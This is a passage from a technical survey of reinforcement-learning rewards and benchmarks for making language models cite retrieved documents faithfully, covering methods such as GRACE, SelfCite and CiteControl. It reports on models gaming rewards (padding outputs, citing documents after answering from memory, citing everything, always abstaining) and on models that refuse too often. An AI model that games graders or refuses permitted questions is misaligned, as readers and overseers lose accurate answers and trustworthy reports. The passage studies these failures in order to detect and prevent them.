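The maximum reward is 2.5 for a question with sufficient evidence and 1.5 for one without, but this difference does little to favour answering because GRPO largely removes it by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose document [2] is present, and half of a group gives complete answers like A while the other half declares the evidence insufficient. Their rewards are 2.5 and 0.5. In a group without [2], the half that tries to answer gets 0.5 and the half that declares the evidence insufficient gets 1.5. In both groups, the better half has an advantage of +1 and the worse half has −1.

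GRACE uses a modified version of DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards groups in which every answer earns the same reward. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues leave out that step, reasoning that their overlap scores vary continuously, so the rewards will differ. This is reasonable for questions with sufficient evidence. For questions without it, the only possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1.5. If all eight answers in a group wrongly claim sufficient evidence, they all earn 0.5 and the model learns nothing from that group.

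### How GRACE builds its training data

The decision gate needs training questions already labeled by whether the evidence is sufficient. Giving half of the questions their supporting passages and the other half random distractors would be simple, but a model could then learn to check only whether the passages are on topic, because they would contain the answer exactly when they were on topic.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues make the two cases look more alike. They start with questions for which people have already marked the answer and the supporting evidence, and then process them as follows:

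1. Five retrieval methods each fetch five passages per question. One always fetches the supporting passages, one chooses at random, and the others use keywords, vector similarity, or vector similarity followed by reranking.
2. For each retrieval method, the questions are split at random into two equal halves, one for sufficient evidence and one for insufficient.
3. In the sufficient half, any missing supporting passage replaces the lowest-ranked passage. In the insufficient half, distractors replace all the supporting passages.
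4. The results from all five methods go into one training set, without duplicates.

The number of passages stays the same, so it gives no clue to the right decision. The distractors range from random text to passages that closely resemble the question. Because each retrieval method has its own random split, about 15 in 16 questions should appear both with and without sufficient evidence, so the model can't learn the right decision from the question alone.

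It also matters that the training examples are split equally between questions the supplied documents can answer and questions they can't. Good retrieval methods usually find the supporting passages, so without this split most examples would call for an answer, and a model could earn a high average reward by always giving one.

### What GRACE achieved with 2,000 annotated questions

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues trained one version of each model on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require information from more than one Wikipedia passage. These are the results for Qwen3 4B on 500 test questions, as percentages:

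| Method | Correct when evidence is sufficient | Insufficiency recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with three examples | 89.5 | 60.8 | 77.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on GRACE's data | 84.1 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| Trust-Align | 11.5 | 96.6 | 46.2 |
| ARENA | 90.5 | 38.7 | 69.4 |
| GRACE | 91.6 | 66.2 | 81.2 |

ARENA also uses reinforcement learning, but its reward doesn't account for missing evidence. It scores low on recognising when evidence is insufficient, which shows why that decision needs its own reward. Trust-Align refuses too often, as it did on ExpertQA. The comparison somewhat favours GRACE, because GRACE trained on questions from the same dataset as the test, while Trust-Align and ARENA used their own training data.

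GRACE's lead over simple prompting is only 3.4 points on 500 questions, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the gap could be partly chance. The evidence is stronger on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, where GRACE trained on the full set of 2,593 examples. Recognition of insufficient evidence rose from 42.2% to 74.9%, although accuracy on questions with sufficient evidence fell from 78.8% to 74.3%.

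GRACE worked less well for Llama 3.1 8B. On HotpotQA, it reached 70.8% overall, compared with 72.4% for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The GRACE-trained model recognised insufficient evidence in only 44.6% of the relevant cases, compared with 89.2% for the prompted model. The prompted model scored higher on these cases by refusing far too often, and it answered only 27.4% of the other questions correctly.

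Training also transferred poorly to a new dataset. A Qwen3 4B model trained on different data scored 78.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 77.8% from prompting alone and 81.2% from training on HotpotQA. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues call this robust because 78.0% is not far below 81.2%, but the small gain over prompting suggests that a developer would need annotated questions about their own kind of documents to get most of the benefit.

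They also changed parts of the method one at a time. The overlap column is the average ROUGE-L score of the quoted evidence, out of 100:

| Version | Overall accuracy (%) | Evidence overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Full GRACE | 81.2 | 70.4 |
| Simple training data | 78.4 | 45.4 |
| One retrieval method | 78.4 | 59.7 |
| No passages inserted or removed | 82.0 | 62.6 |
| Equal weights for evidence and answer | 75.8 | 60.8 |
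| Exact-match reward | 80.4 | 21.8 |

A model can answer accurately and still quote poor evidence. The version trained with the exact-match reward was less than a point lower in accuracy, but its quotations were much worse. That reward gives a quotation with one missing word as little credit as an irrelevant one.

Leaving the retrieved passages unchanged seemed to help slightly, but only when the test used a retrieval method from the training data. With an unfamiliar retrieval method, the full version scored 83.6%, compared with 80.6% for the version with unchanged passages.

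GRACE needs few questions, but someone has to mark the supporting evidence for each one. HotpotQA and QASPER already include those labels.

### Checking citations against a known source

If the training data identifies the right source, a program can check the model's citation against it without an entailment model. *GenProve* (2026) does this sentence by sentence. Each sentence in its reference answers has a label that gives the source document, the source sentence, and whether the answer quotes, compresses or draws an inference from that source sentence. The reward combines an F1 score, which compares the model's labels with the reference labels, and a score for the content of the answer.

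*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses an even simpler check. It gives a search agent a passage from a published paper and rewards the agent for finding the work that the author cited there. This check is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it penalizes an agent for finding a different paper that supports the passage equally well.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCite-RL*, apply the idea to images of pages, including charts and tables. A citation here is a rectangle around the evidence. The model searches for a page, crops it in several steps to narrow down the relevant area, and then gives its answer and a final rectangle. The reward is a weighted sum:

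| What the reward measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer matches the known answer | 0.40 |
| How closely the final rectangle fits the true one | 0.35 |
| How early the search finds the right page | 0.15 |
| How much of the true area remains in the last crop | 0.10 |

A response that skips the search, the crop or the citation earns 0.

The fit of the final rectangle is the area it shares with the true rectangle, divided by the total area the two cover. The score for the last crop is the area the crop shares with the true rectangle, divided by the area of the true rectangle. If the evidence covers 10 square centimetres, a 20-square-centimetre rectangle that contains all of it has a fit of 0.5 but a crop score of 1. A whole A4 page would also have a crop score of 1, but its fit would be about 0.016. The crop score discourages the model from cropping away evidence too early, and the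 fit score rewards it for narrowing the citation.

Removing parts of the reward showed that the two scores need each other. These results are for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about Wikipedia pages. The citation score is the average fit, as a percentage:

| Reward | Answer accuracy (%) | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 60.0 | 36.1 |
| Without the last-crop score | 57.6 | 34.5 |
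| Without the final-rectangle score | 54.0 | 13.2 |
| Without either citation score | 54.2 | 20.6 |
| Without the answer score | 53.2 | 41.7 |

With only the crop score, citations were worse than with no citation reward at all, because the model could score well by using very large crops. Rewarding citations also improved the answers by about six points. But the model with no reward for its answer produced the best citations, which suggests some competition between the two goals.

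Training improved answers less consistently in a 3-billion-parameter model. On financial documents, the trained model answered 13.3% of questions correctly, compared with 15.2% for the same base model with ordinary retrieval.

A cited rectangle can overlap the right area and still omit a row label or a date, so Zhao, Liu and colleagues used a judge model to check whether the cited area was enough to support the answer. On the Wikipedia pages, the share of responses with an adequate citation rose from 22.8% without the citation rewards to 44.8% with them. With the rewards, 60% of the answers were correct, so at least 15% of all responses gave a correct answer with an inadequate citation.

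### Rewarding a chain of evidence

Search agents often learn from questions that contain a long chain of clues. The usual reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so two agents that give the same answer get the same reward, even if one followed the whole chain and the other skipped most of it.

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) give an example question that leads from a charity to a hospital to a city famous for its stone buildings, then asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. One agent wondered whether the city was Ottawa, gave up on that clue, and worked only from the description of the road. It correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission and earned the full reward. Another agent identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited evidence for each step. A simple right-or-wrong reward scores the two responses the same.

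Their solution is a citation-aware rubric reward. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts with placeholders for the unknown names. For the museum question, these could be "X is the capital of Tarvenia" and "the city museum in X reopened in Y". A judge model then scores each response in three steps:

1. **Names:** It checks whether the response names everything that a fact refers to.
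2. **Support:** It fills in the names and checks whether the pages cited in the response support the fact.
3. **Connection:** The program keeps only the facts that link to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

The rubric score is the share of facts that pass all three steps. The connection step stops an agent from earning points for true facts unrelated to its answer.

The agent gets no credit for the rubric unless its answer is correct. The reward is

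R = 0.7 × outcome + 0.3 × outcome × (rubric score / highest rubric score in the group)

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If at least one response in the group satisfies both facts, responses to the museum question score as follows:

| Response | Facts satisfied | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The city museum in Dorvik, Tarvenia's capital, reopened in 2019 [2][4]" | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
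| "The city museum in Dorvik reopened in 2019 [4]" | 1 of 2 | 0.85 |
| "The city museum in Tarvenia's capital reopened in 2019 [2][4]" | 0 of 2 | 0.70 |
| "The city museum in Port Halsa reopened in 2011 [1]" | Not counted | 0 |

The third response is a good answer by ALCE's standards, but it satisfies neither fact because it never names Dorvik. A reader can follow the whole chain when the agent has to state each intermediate step.

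The reward uses only text that the agent saw during its search, so an invented URL provides no support. But it pools the text from all the cited pages before checking the facts, so a response that swapped the citations for the capital and the reopening date would still pass. A reader who followed either link would find the wrong evidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. The agents trained with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and the test also gave them twice as much. These are the percentages of correct answers for the 30-billion-parameter model:

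| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 20.5 |
| + reward for the answer only | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| + reward for the answer and the evidence | 17.9 | 24.8 |

Rewarding only the answer helped the agent within the training limit, but made it worse than the fine-tuned model when it had more room to search. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent had learned to guess from the last few clues, which saves tokens on easier questions but fails on harder ones. The agent trained with the combined reward kept searching for evidence and made better use of the extra room.

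They also compared the evidence on questions that all the agents had answered correctly. Each question had an average of 10.1 facts to establish. The fine-tuned agent established 4.5, the agent rewarded only for answers 4.0, and the agent with the combined reward 5.2. The combined reward improved the evidence, but the agent trained with it still failed to establish about half of the facts.

The placement of the gate matters in this method, as it does in GRACE. When Zhang and colleagues gave rubric points to wrong answers too, accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. In a group with few correct answers, a well-cited wrong answer could score above average, as answer B did in the museum example. Removing the connection step reduced accuracy to 15.1%, and removing the check for names reduced it to 16.5%.

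Rewarding models for evidence can give them new ways to cheat. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages per response, so that an agent can't earn credit for support by citing everything it finds. For the same reason, *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical system with a similar reward, limits how much the model can retrieve. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that models rewarded for supported sentences learned to copy from their documents.

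The judge model is another possible weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that it agreed with human judgments on 97.7% of 128 names and 95.1% of 164 facts. It did much better than the judges in FACTS Grounding, perhaps because checking one short fact is easier than checking a long response. But the sample covered only ten responses, all from the agent before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how accurate the judge is after an agent has spent thousands of attempts learning what the judge accepts.

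## Can a model score well without relying on the documents?

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Germany?" and one supplied document states that the capital is Berlin. A model could read the answer there and cite the document. It could also recall the answer from training, then find the document that supports it and cite that. Both methods produce the same text, so a grader that checks only the text gives them the same score.

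*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also had a causal influence on the statement. Correctness is the corroborative support that Buchmann and Gurevych require.

A post-rationalised citation supports the statement, but the model answered from parametric memory and added the citation afterwards. Wallat and colleagues also use the term for citations that don't support the statement. For example, a model that can answer from memory might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

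### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. It answered 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages supplied for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, added it to the end of a document that didn't support the claim, and asked the question again.

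In a test by Wallat and colleagues, a model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited passages [1] and [2]. When the researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model gave the same answer but also cited that passage.

They planted phrases in three kinds of document:

| Document that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared in the answer | Planted document cited for it |
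|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The abstract describes this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the 57% is a share of only the doctored cases in which the model repeated the original phrase. As a share of all 702 tests, it would be 39%. Neither figure measures how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, since ordinary documents don't have the model's own words pasted into them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the 57% as a rate for current systems.

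An extra citation also doesn't show that the original ones were unfaithful. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement on average, and in the *Rocky* example it may well have taken the answer from [1] or [2]. The experiment shows that matching words are often enough for the model to cite a document, but not where the answer came from. It would also miss a post-rationalised citation to a document that does support the statement.

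Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted documents could have supplied the answers. For the 273 cases in the second row, they gave the model only the planted document, and it produced the original phrase 57 times. With only the originally cited documents, it did so 111 times. The planted documents were weaker evidence, as intended. But even with the original documents, the model failed to produce the phrase more than half the time, so its answers were too unstable for this check to show much.

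Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a stricter version of the test on Qwen2.5 7B. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so it could cite the planted passage only if it stopped citing the original one. In one case, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in the Batman film and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the summary instead.

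Khan and Bhuyan planted four words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which all use Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web text. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 57%, because the model and the number of citations per statement were different, and Khan and Bhuyan kept the cases in which the answer had changed.

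They added a control to the original method by also running the test without the planted words. For uncited passages the control rate is zero, because removing the words restores the original input. The control matters much more for passages that the model has already cited for another statement. Counting citations anywhere in the answer, the model cited these passages in 100% of cases before planting and 79–90% after, so the high rate after planting doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations.

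Khan and Bhuyan concede that the model could simply have been following instructions, since it was told to answer from the passages and the planted words are in the passage it cited. That explanation seems unconvincing for "Heath Ledger plays the", which names neither the role nor the film. It may hold for some other phrases, but Khan and Bhuyan did not check a sample by hand.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards that mainly check the final answer. None was detectably more faithful than the original model, and one, R-Search, was three points worse on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect a change of about seven points, so it rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The study also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for their own.

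### Removing the cited source

A more direct causal test is to remove the cited passage. If the model becomes less likely to write the statement, the passage was necessary. To test whether the passage was also sufficient, researchers can keep only that passage and see whether the statement stays just as likely.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn these two tests into a reward. For a statement r, the full context C and the cited sentences E, they compute

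drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The reward is the sum of the two. The term log p(r | C) cancels, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The model computes these probabilities itself, so the reward needs no human labels and no separate grader.

SelfCite cites individual sentences, and each document in the Tarvenia museum example is one sentence. The table below uses invented probabilities for the statement that the museum in the capital reopened in 2019. The statement's probability is 0.60 with all four documents.

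| Citation | Probability without the cited documents | Probability with only the cited documents | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2][4] | 0.02 | 0.66 | 3.40 | 0.10 | 3.50 |
| [2][3][4] | 0.02 | 0.65 | 3.40 | 0.08 | 3.48 |
| [4] | 0.03 | 0.40 | 3.00 | −0.41 | 2.59 |
| [3] | 0.62 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −3.40 | −3.43 |

Leaving out [2], which identifies the capital, lowers the reward by about 0.9. Adding the railway document [3] lowers it by only 0.02, because that document neither helps nor distracts the model much. The reward therefore strongly penalizes missing evidence but barely discourages unnecessary citations.

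Chuang and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could already cite. For each statement it wrote, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They excluded any citation longer than 384 tokens unless it was a single sentence. They then trained the model on about 2,000 preference pairs using SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Both responses in a pair made the same statements, but the preferred one had better citations.

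On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with sampling alone, 77.9 with training alone, and 79.1 with both. GPT-4o scored these citations by whether the source supported the statement, so the results show that a causal reward can make citations more correct, but not how much more faithful they became.

Removal tests can mislead when a model can get an answer from more than one source. If it already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, removing the document that says so barely lowers the statement's probability. This shows that the model could have answered from memory, but it may still have used the document. The drop is also small when a second document states the same fact. SelfCite trains on pairs of responses that make the same statements, so the training improves the choice of citation but doesn't discourage answers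 from memory.

### Looking inside the model

Removal tests treat the model as a closed box. Two studies from 2026 examined the internal computations that produce a citation.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to cite a document. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. If a copied value changed the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence, that part of the network had influenced the decision.

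One question was "What is the capital of Uganda?", with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The question was the same in both runs, but the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question depended on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Copying that representation between runs was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour. The representation at the point where the model writes its answer had less influence than van Dort and Heuss expected. They conclude that the model relies heavily on the shallow rule of citing when the document and the question mention the same entity.

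The experiment probably can't distinguish this rule from a better one. The irrelevant documents were randomly chosen facts of the same form, presumably about other entities, so any document that mentioned Uganda would also have contained the answer. A stronger test would use a document about Uganda that never mentions its capital.

Van Dort and Heuss also showed that they could control this behaviour by amplifying the relevant parts of the network. A 20% increase restored more than 90% of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. On HotpotQA, where the model had to cite exactly the right set of documents, the same change raised its success rate from 0.1% to 2.4%. But a model that cites more readily isn't necessarily more faithful. The study covered one model, mostly with a single document at a time. It didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so it can't show that any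 of them came from memory.

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) used internal signals to detect citations that don't support their statements. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger Llama model labelled each citation as correct or not. Its labels agreed substantially with those of human assessors (kappa 0.68).

For each citation, *FACTUM* computes four scores from two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier text, including the documents. Researchers think feed-forward layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

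- **Context alignment:** How similar the citation's internal representation is to the document text that the model attends to.
- **First-token attention:** How much attention goes to the first token of the input, which Dassen and colleagues associate with combining information.
- **Parametric force:** How much the feed-forward layers change the internal state.
- **Pathway alignment:** Whether the attention and feed-forward layers push the internal state in the same direction.

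Dassen and colleagues found that correct citations had more parametric force than bad ones in both models, so bad citations probably don't come simply from relying on memory too much. They suggest that a model's stored knowledge can help to confirm what it reads. Suppressing that knowledge might therefore make citations worse, although they didn't test this by intervening in the model.

They also argue that larger models cite differently, because pathway alignment was higher for correct citations in the 3B model but lower in the 8B model. The evidence for this is thin, since only the most accurate of their three types of classifier showed the reversal.

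*FACTUM* isn't accurate enough to use alone. Its best AUC was 0.737, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen bad citation above a randomly chosen good one 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dassen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 37.5% over earlier methods, but that figure comes from a comparison with a detector that scored 0.536. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty scored 0.671. On the 8B model, *FACTUM* caught 69% of the bad citations, but about two-thirds of the citations it flagged were good. Its labels concern support, so it doesn't measure faithfulness.

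### What happens if the reward checks only that a source exists?

A student project from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning shows what a very narrow reward does. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with references from parametric memory, without any supplied documents. A program searched for each reference in two scholarly databases, Crossref and OpenAlex. The reward was

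R = (real references − 2 × invented references) / all references − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation)

A response with no references received −1.

Training slightly reduced the share of references that the model invented, from 85.5% to 76.7% at the best point in training. Over the same 40 test questions, with four answers to each, the number of real references rose from 168 to 287. An untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters invented 68.5% of its references, so a larger model helped more than the training did. Goyal used one evaluation set and one random seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

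The reward did not depend on whether a reference was relevant. Asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a study on that subject. After training, the model tended to cite better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Famous papers are easier to recall correctly, so this reward favours them even when they don't answer the question.

The share of references with a DOI also fell, from 54% to 14%. Goyal interprets this as the model learning to cite more carefully, since an invented DOI often points to a different paper. But a DOI is the easiest way for a reader to find the source, and the model largely stopped giving DOIs when it could have learned to give correct ones.

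Goyal checked for several kinds of cheating, such as repeating the same references across questions, and found none. However, the model could have exploited the reward by giving no references, which it didn't learn to do. An answer that cites nothing gets −1. If every sentence has a citation and a share v of the references is real, the reward is 3v − 2, which is higher than −1 only if more than a third of the references are real. The trained model's mean reward was −1.31, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing. It probably didn't learn this because it almost never sampled answers without references, and GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples.

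In the museum example, a reward that checks only whether a cited document exists would penalize a citation to [7] but accept the railway document as a source for the reopening date.

### Other ways to earn a reward without grounding

Better rewards also check answers and support, but they leave other shortcuts open.

| Shortcut | Countermeasure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory and cite a matching document | Penalise citations that move to planted words | Proposed by Khan and Bhuyan, but not tested |
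| Cite every document | Penalise unnecessary citations, or balance their length in the training pairs | Tested in *SelfCite*, where balancing worked |
| Always abstain | Include answerable questions and reward good answers more than refusals | Tested in Ground-GRPO and *GRACE*, with mixed results |
| Copy the right evidence without using it | Change the evidence and check that the answer changes | Sun and colleagues tested models with altered passages, but did not train on this check |
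| Exploit the grader | Evaluate with a different grader and check a sample by hand | Reveals the problem, but does not prevent it |

**Answering from memory** is the hardest shortcut to prevent. Training on unanswerable questions doesn't stop it, because when the documents contain the answer, a model earns the same reward for recalling it as for reading it. Khan and Bhuyan propose planting words from the model's answer in an uncited passage during training, running the model again, and penalising it if the citation moves. This needs no judge model but takes extra computation. Their test always puts the words at the end of the passage, so a model might learn to ignore the last few words of every passage. Varying the position would make that harder.

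Training on fictional entities, like those in Buchmann and Gurevych's test set, is another defence, because the model can earn the reward reliably only by reading the documents. It might still answer from memory when asked about a real country.

**Citing too much** was a real problem for *SelfCite*. The preferred responses tended to have slightly longer citations, and the model learned to cite more text without choosing it better. Chuang and colleagues therefore added random nearby sentences to the rejected response's citations whenever they were shorter. These are the results on HotpotQA:

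| Model | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Trained without length balancing | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| Trained with length balancing | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |

Training without balancing made the model worse. Balancing didn't completely remove the problem. With 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citation length rose to 195 tokens and citation F1 fell back to 64.4.

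**Always abstaining** can score well. In the second stage of Ground-GRPO, a model that refuses every question would average about 2.5 points, compared with about 3.25 for a model that always responds correctly. It would also outscore a model that answers everything, unless that model gives correct and well-cited answers to more than half of the answerable questions. However, one model trained with this reward went to the opposite extreme, so the right balance between answering and refusing depends on the model as well as the reward.

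A model trained to quote before it answers could copy the right sentences and still take the answer from memory. This is a risk with *GRACE*, which rewards the quotation and the answer separately. One could test for this directly by changing "2019" to "2017" in the museum document. A model that only copies would change its quotation but not its answer. Wallat and colleagues list a similar condition for faithfulness, but they leave testing it to future work because it would require a better understanding of the model's internal decisions.

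A model can exploit the grader whenever the grader can be wrong. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a model trained to write biographies padded them with plausible details, which raised its score for detail from 0.30 to 0.96 while its correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) warns that if a judge looks up sources on the web, its own grounding can also degrade over time.

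### Do readers need more than support?

One reply is that readers need a source that supports the statement and don't need to know how the model produced it. People often remember a fact first and look up a reference afterwards, and nobody minds if the reference is good. GopherCite also worked in this order.

The reply is right when the reader opens the source and finds that it fully supports the claim. A tenant who reads the cited clause and sees that it forbids pets loses nothing if the model only guessed that it would. But the reply doesn't apply to most of the citations that the planting tests caught. A passage about Nixon doesn't support a claim about *Rocky*, so that citation fails even the weaker standard that a source must support the claim.

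Support from the cited document is less adequate when readers don't check it, because they may take the citation as a sign that the model got its answer from a trustworthy document. Dassen and colleagues made this point by citing Shakespeare in their introduction for a claim about citations and trust, then admitting at the end that the citation was deliberately false. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either omit the citation or name its memory as the source. That would suit the looser rule, but only if the model could tell where its answer came from.

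Whether a model's answer came from the documents also matters when the documents can change. Suppose a shop's returns policy has allowed 30 days for years, and a model learned this in training. It can answer "30 days", cite the current policy and get full marks for support without having used the document. If the shop then shortens the period to 14 days, the model may still answer "30 days" and cite the new policy. The shop could not have predicted this from the earlier scores, but it could have found the problem by changing the number in a test copy of the policy and asking again.

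## How does reliability change with the difficulty of the documents?

Buchmann and Gurevych gave Llama 3.1 8B four sets of questions, with about 20 documents per question. On the two sets where one document was enough, the model cited over 99% of the documents that its correct answers depended on. On the two sets that mostly required several documents, it cited 54.3% and 61.6%. The average over the four sets was 78.7%, so a company that picked the model for its average would get worse citations than it expected on questions that join two documents.

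### From one document to a chain

These results come from CiteControl, a benchmark that varies how an answer relates to its evidence. It covers 18 models and four sets of questions:

| Set | Documents needed | Where the answer's words appear |
|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | One | In that document |
| BoolQ-M | One | Nowhere, since the answer is "yes" or "no" |
| MuSiQue | Two to four, in a chain | In the last document of the chain |
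| NeoQA | Two news articles | In the second article of a chain, or in neither if the model has to compute the time between two events |

The main score, filtered recall, is the share of the necessary documents that a model cited, measured only on the questions it answered correctly. It is more lenient than ALCE's recall. For the Tarvenia museum question, "2019 [4]" scores 0.5 under filtered recall and 0 under ALCE's recall. Filtered recall excludes "2011 [1]" because it is a response failure.

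To keep models from citing everything, the benchmark counts only the first n + 1 citations when n documents are necessary. If two are necessary, "2019 [2][3][4]" scores 1, but "2019 [1][2][3][4]" scores 0.5 because [4] is the fourth citation and isn't counted.

These are the filtered recall scores for ten of the models. The last column shows the percentage of MuSiQue questions each model answered correctly.

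| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA | MuSiQue answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 | 54.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 99.2 | 99.4 | 75.4 | 72.2 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 | 29.6 |
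| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.1 | 98.6 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.5 | 89.9 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 11.5 |

On the single-document sets, almost every model with 3 billion parameters or more is close to perfect, so GPT-5.2 scores about the same as a model that runs on a laptop. On MuSiQue, the gap between them is about 40 points. Llama 3.2 1B fails even on RepliQA, where it has to cite the one paragraph that contains its answer word for word. Larger models aren't always better, since Llama 3.3 70B cited chains worse than Llama 3.1 8B.

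Because of the filter, each model's score covers a different set of questions. Qwen3 0.6B gets 50.0 on MuSiQue, ahead of Llama 3.2 3B, but that score is based on about 27 of the 2,417 questions. The questions weak models answer correctly are presumably the easier ones, so filtered recall probably understates the gap between weak and strong models.

An average recall of 87.0 also leaves many correct answers with incomplete citations. GPT-5.2 answered about 1,658 MuSiQue questions correctly, but Buchmann and Gurevych list 504 of these with incomplete citations. Only about 1,154 questions, or 48% of the set, therefore have both a correct answer and all the evidence a reader needs to verify it. On RepliQA, the figure is 83%. Both percentages are probably a little low, because the benchmark scores answers by word overlap and can reject a correct answer with unusual wording. Llama 3.2 1B gave incomplete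 citations for essentially all of the roughly 278 MuSiQue questions it answered correctly.

### Why the early documents go uncited

When models fail to cite correctly on MuSiQue, they usually leave out documents they needed. In its 504 failures, GPT-5.2 cited on average one document too few, and 88.8% of its citations were right. Llama 3.1 8B was similar, with 1.3 too few and 86.6% right. The missing documents tend to come from the start of the reasoning chain.

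For the museum question, [4] contains "2019" and [2] doesn't. The same pattern holds across MuSiQue, where about 97% of the words in the correct answer appear in the last document of the chain, but only 7–12% appear in the earlier ones, compared with 10% in the distractors. If a model looks for sources by matching its answer against the documents, an early document in the chain looks just like a distractor. This fits the planting experiments, in which a few matching words were often enough to get a document cited.

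A lack of matching words can't be the whole explanation, though. No document in BoolQ-M contains a matching answer, yet most models cite the right one almost every time. On NeoQA, most models cited more completely on the time-span questions, where neither article contains the answer, than on the chains, where one does. Buchmann and Gurevych conclude that an exact match can bias a model towards the document that has it and away from the others.

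The prompt may have made this worse because it required a single phrase with no explanation, so a model could not write "Dorvik, Tarvenia's capital" and cite [2] for it. The same models might cite better if they gave longer answers that state each step, like those Zhang and colleagues reward in their search agents.

Search methods have a different weakness. Dragon, a retriever that compares texts as vectors, was given each question with its correct answer and found 70.4% of the MuSiQue evidence. Only five of the 18 language models had a higher filtered recall. Because Dragon also uses the question, it found the first document of a long chain more often than the second, whereas the language models usually did worse the further back in the chain a document was. Buchmann and Gurevych therefore combined the two approaches in a system called Citention.

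### More documents, more invention

CiteControl holds the number of documents at about 20 and includes only answerable questions. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) increased the context length and included questions about things the documents never mention. The study covered 35 open-weight models and used 172 billion tokens.

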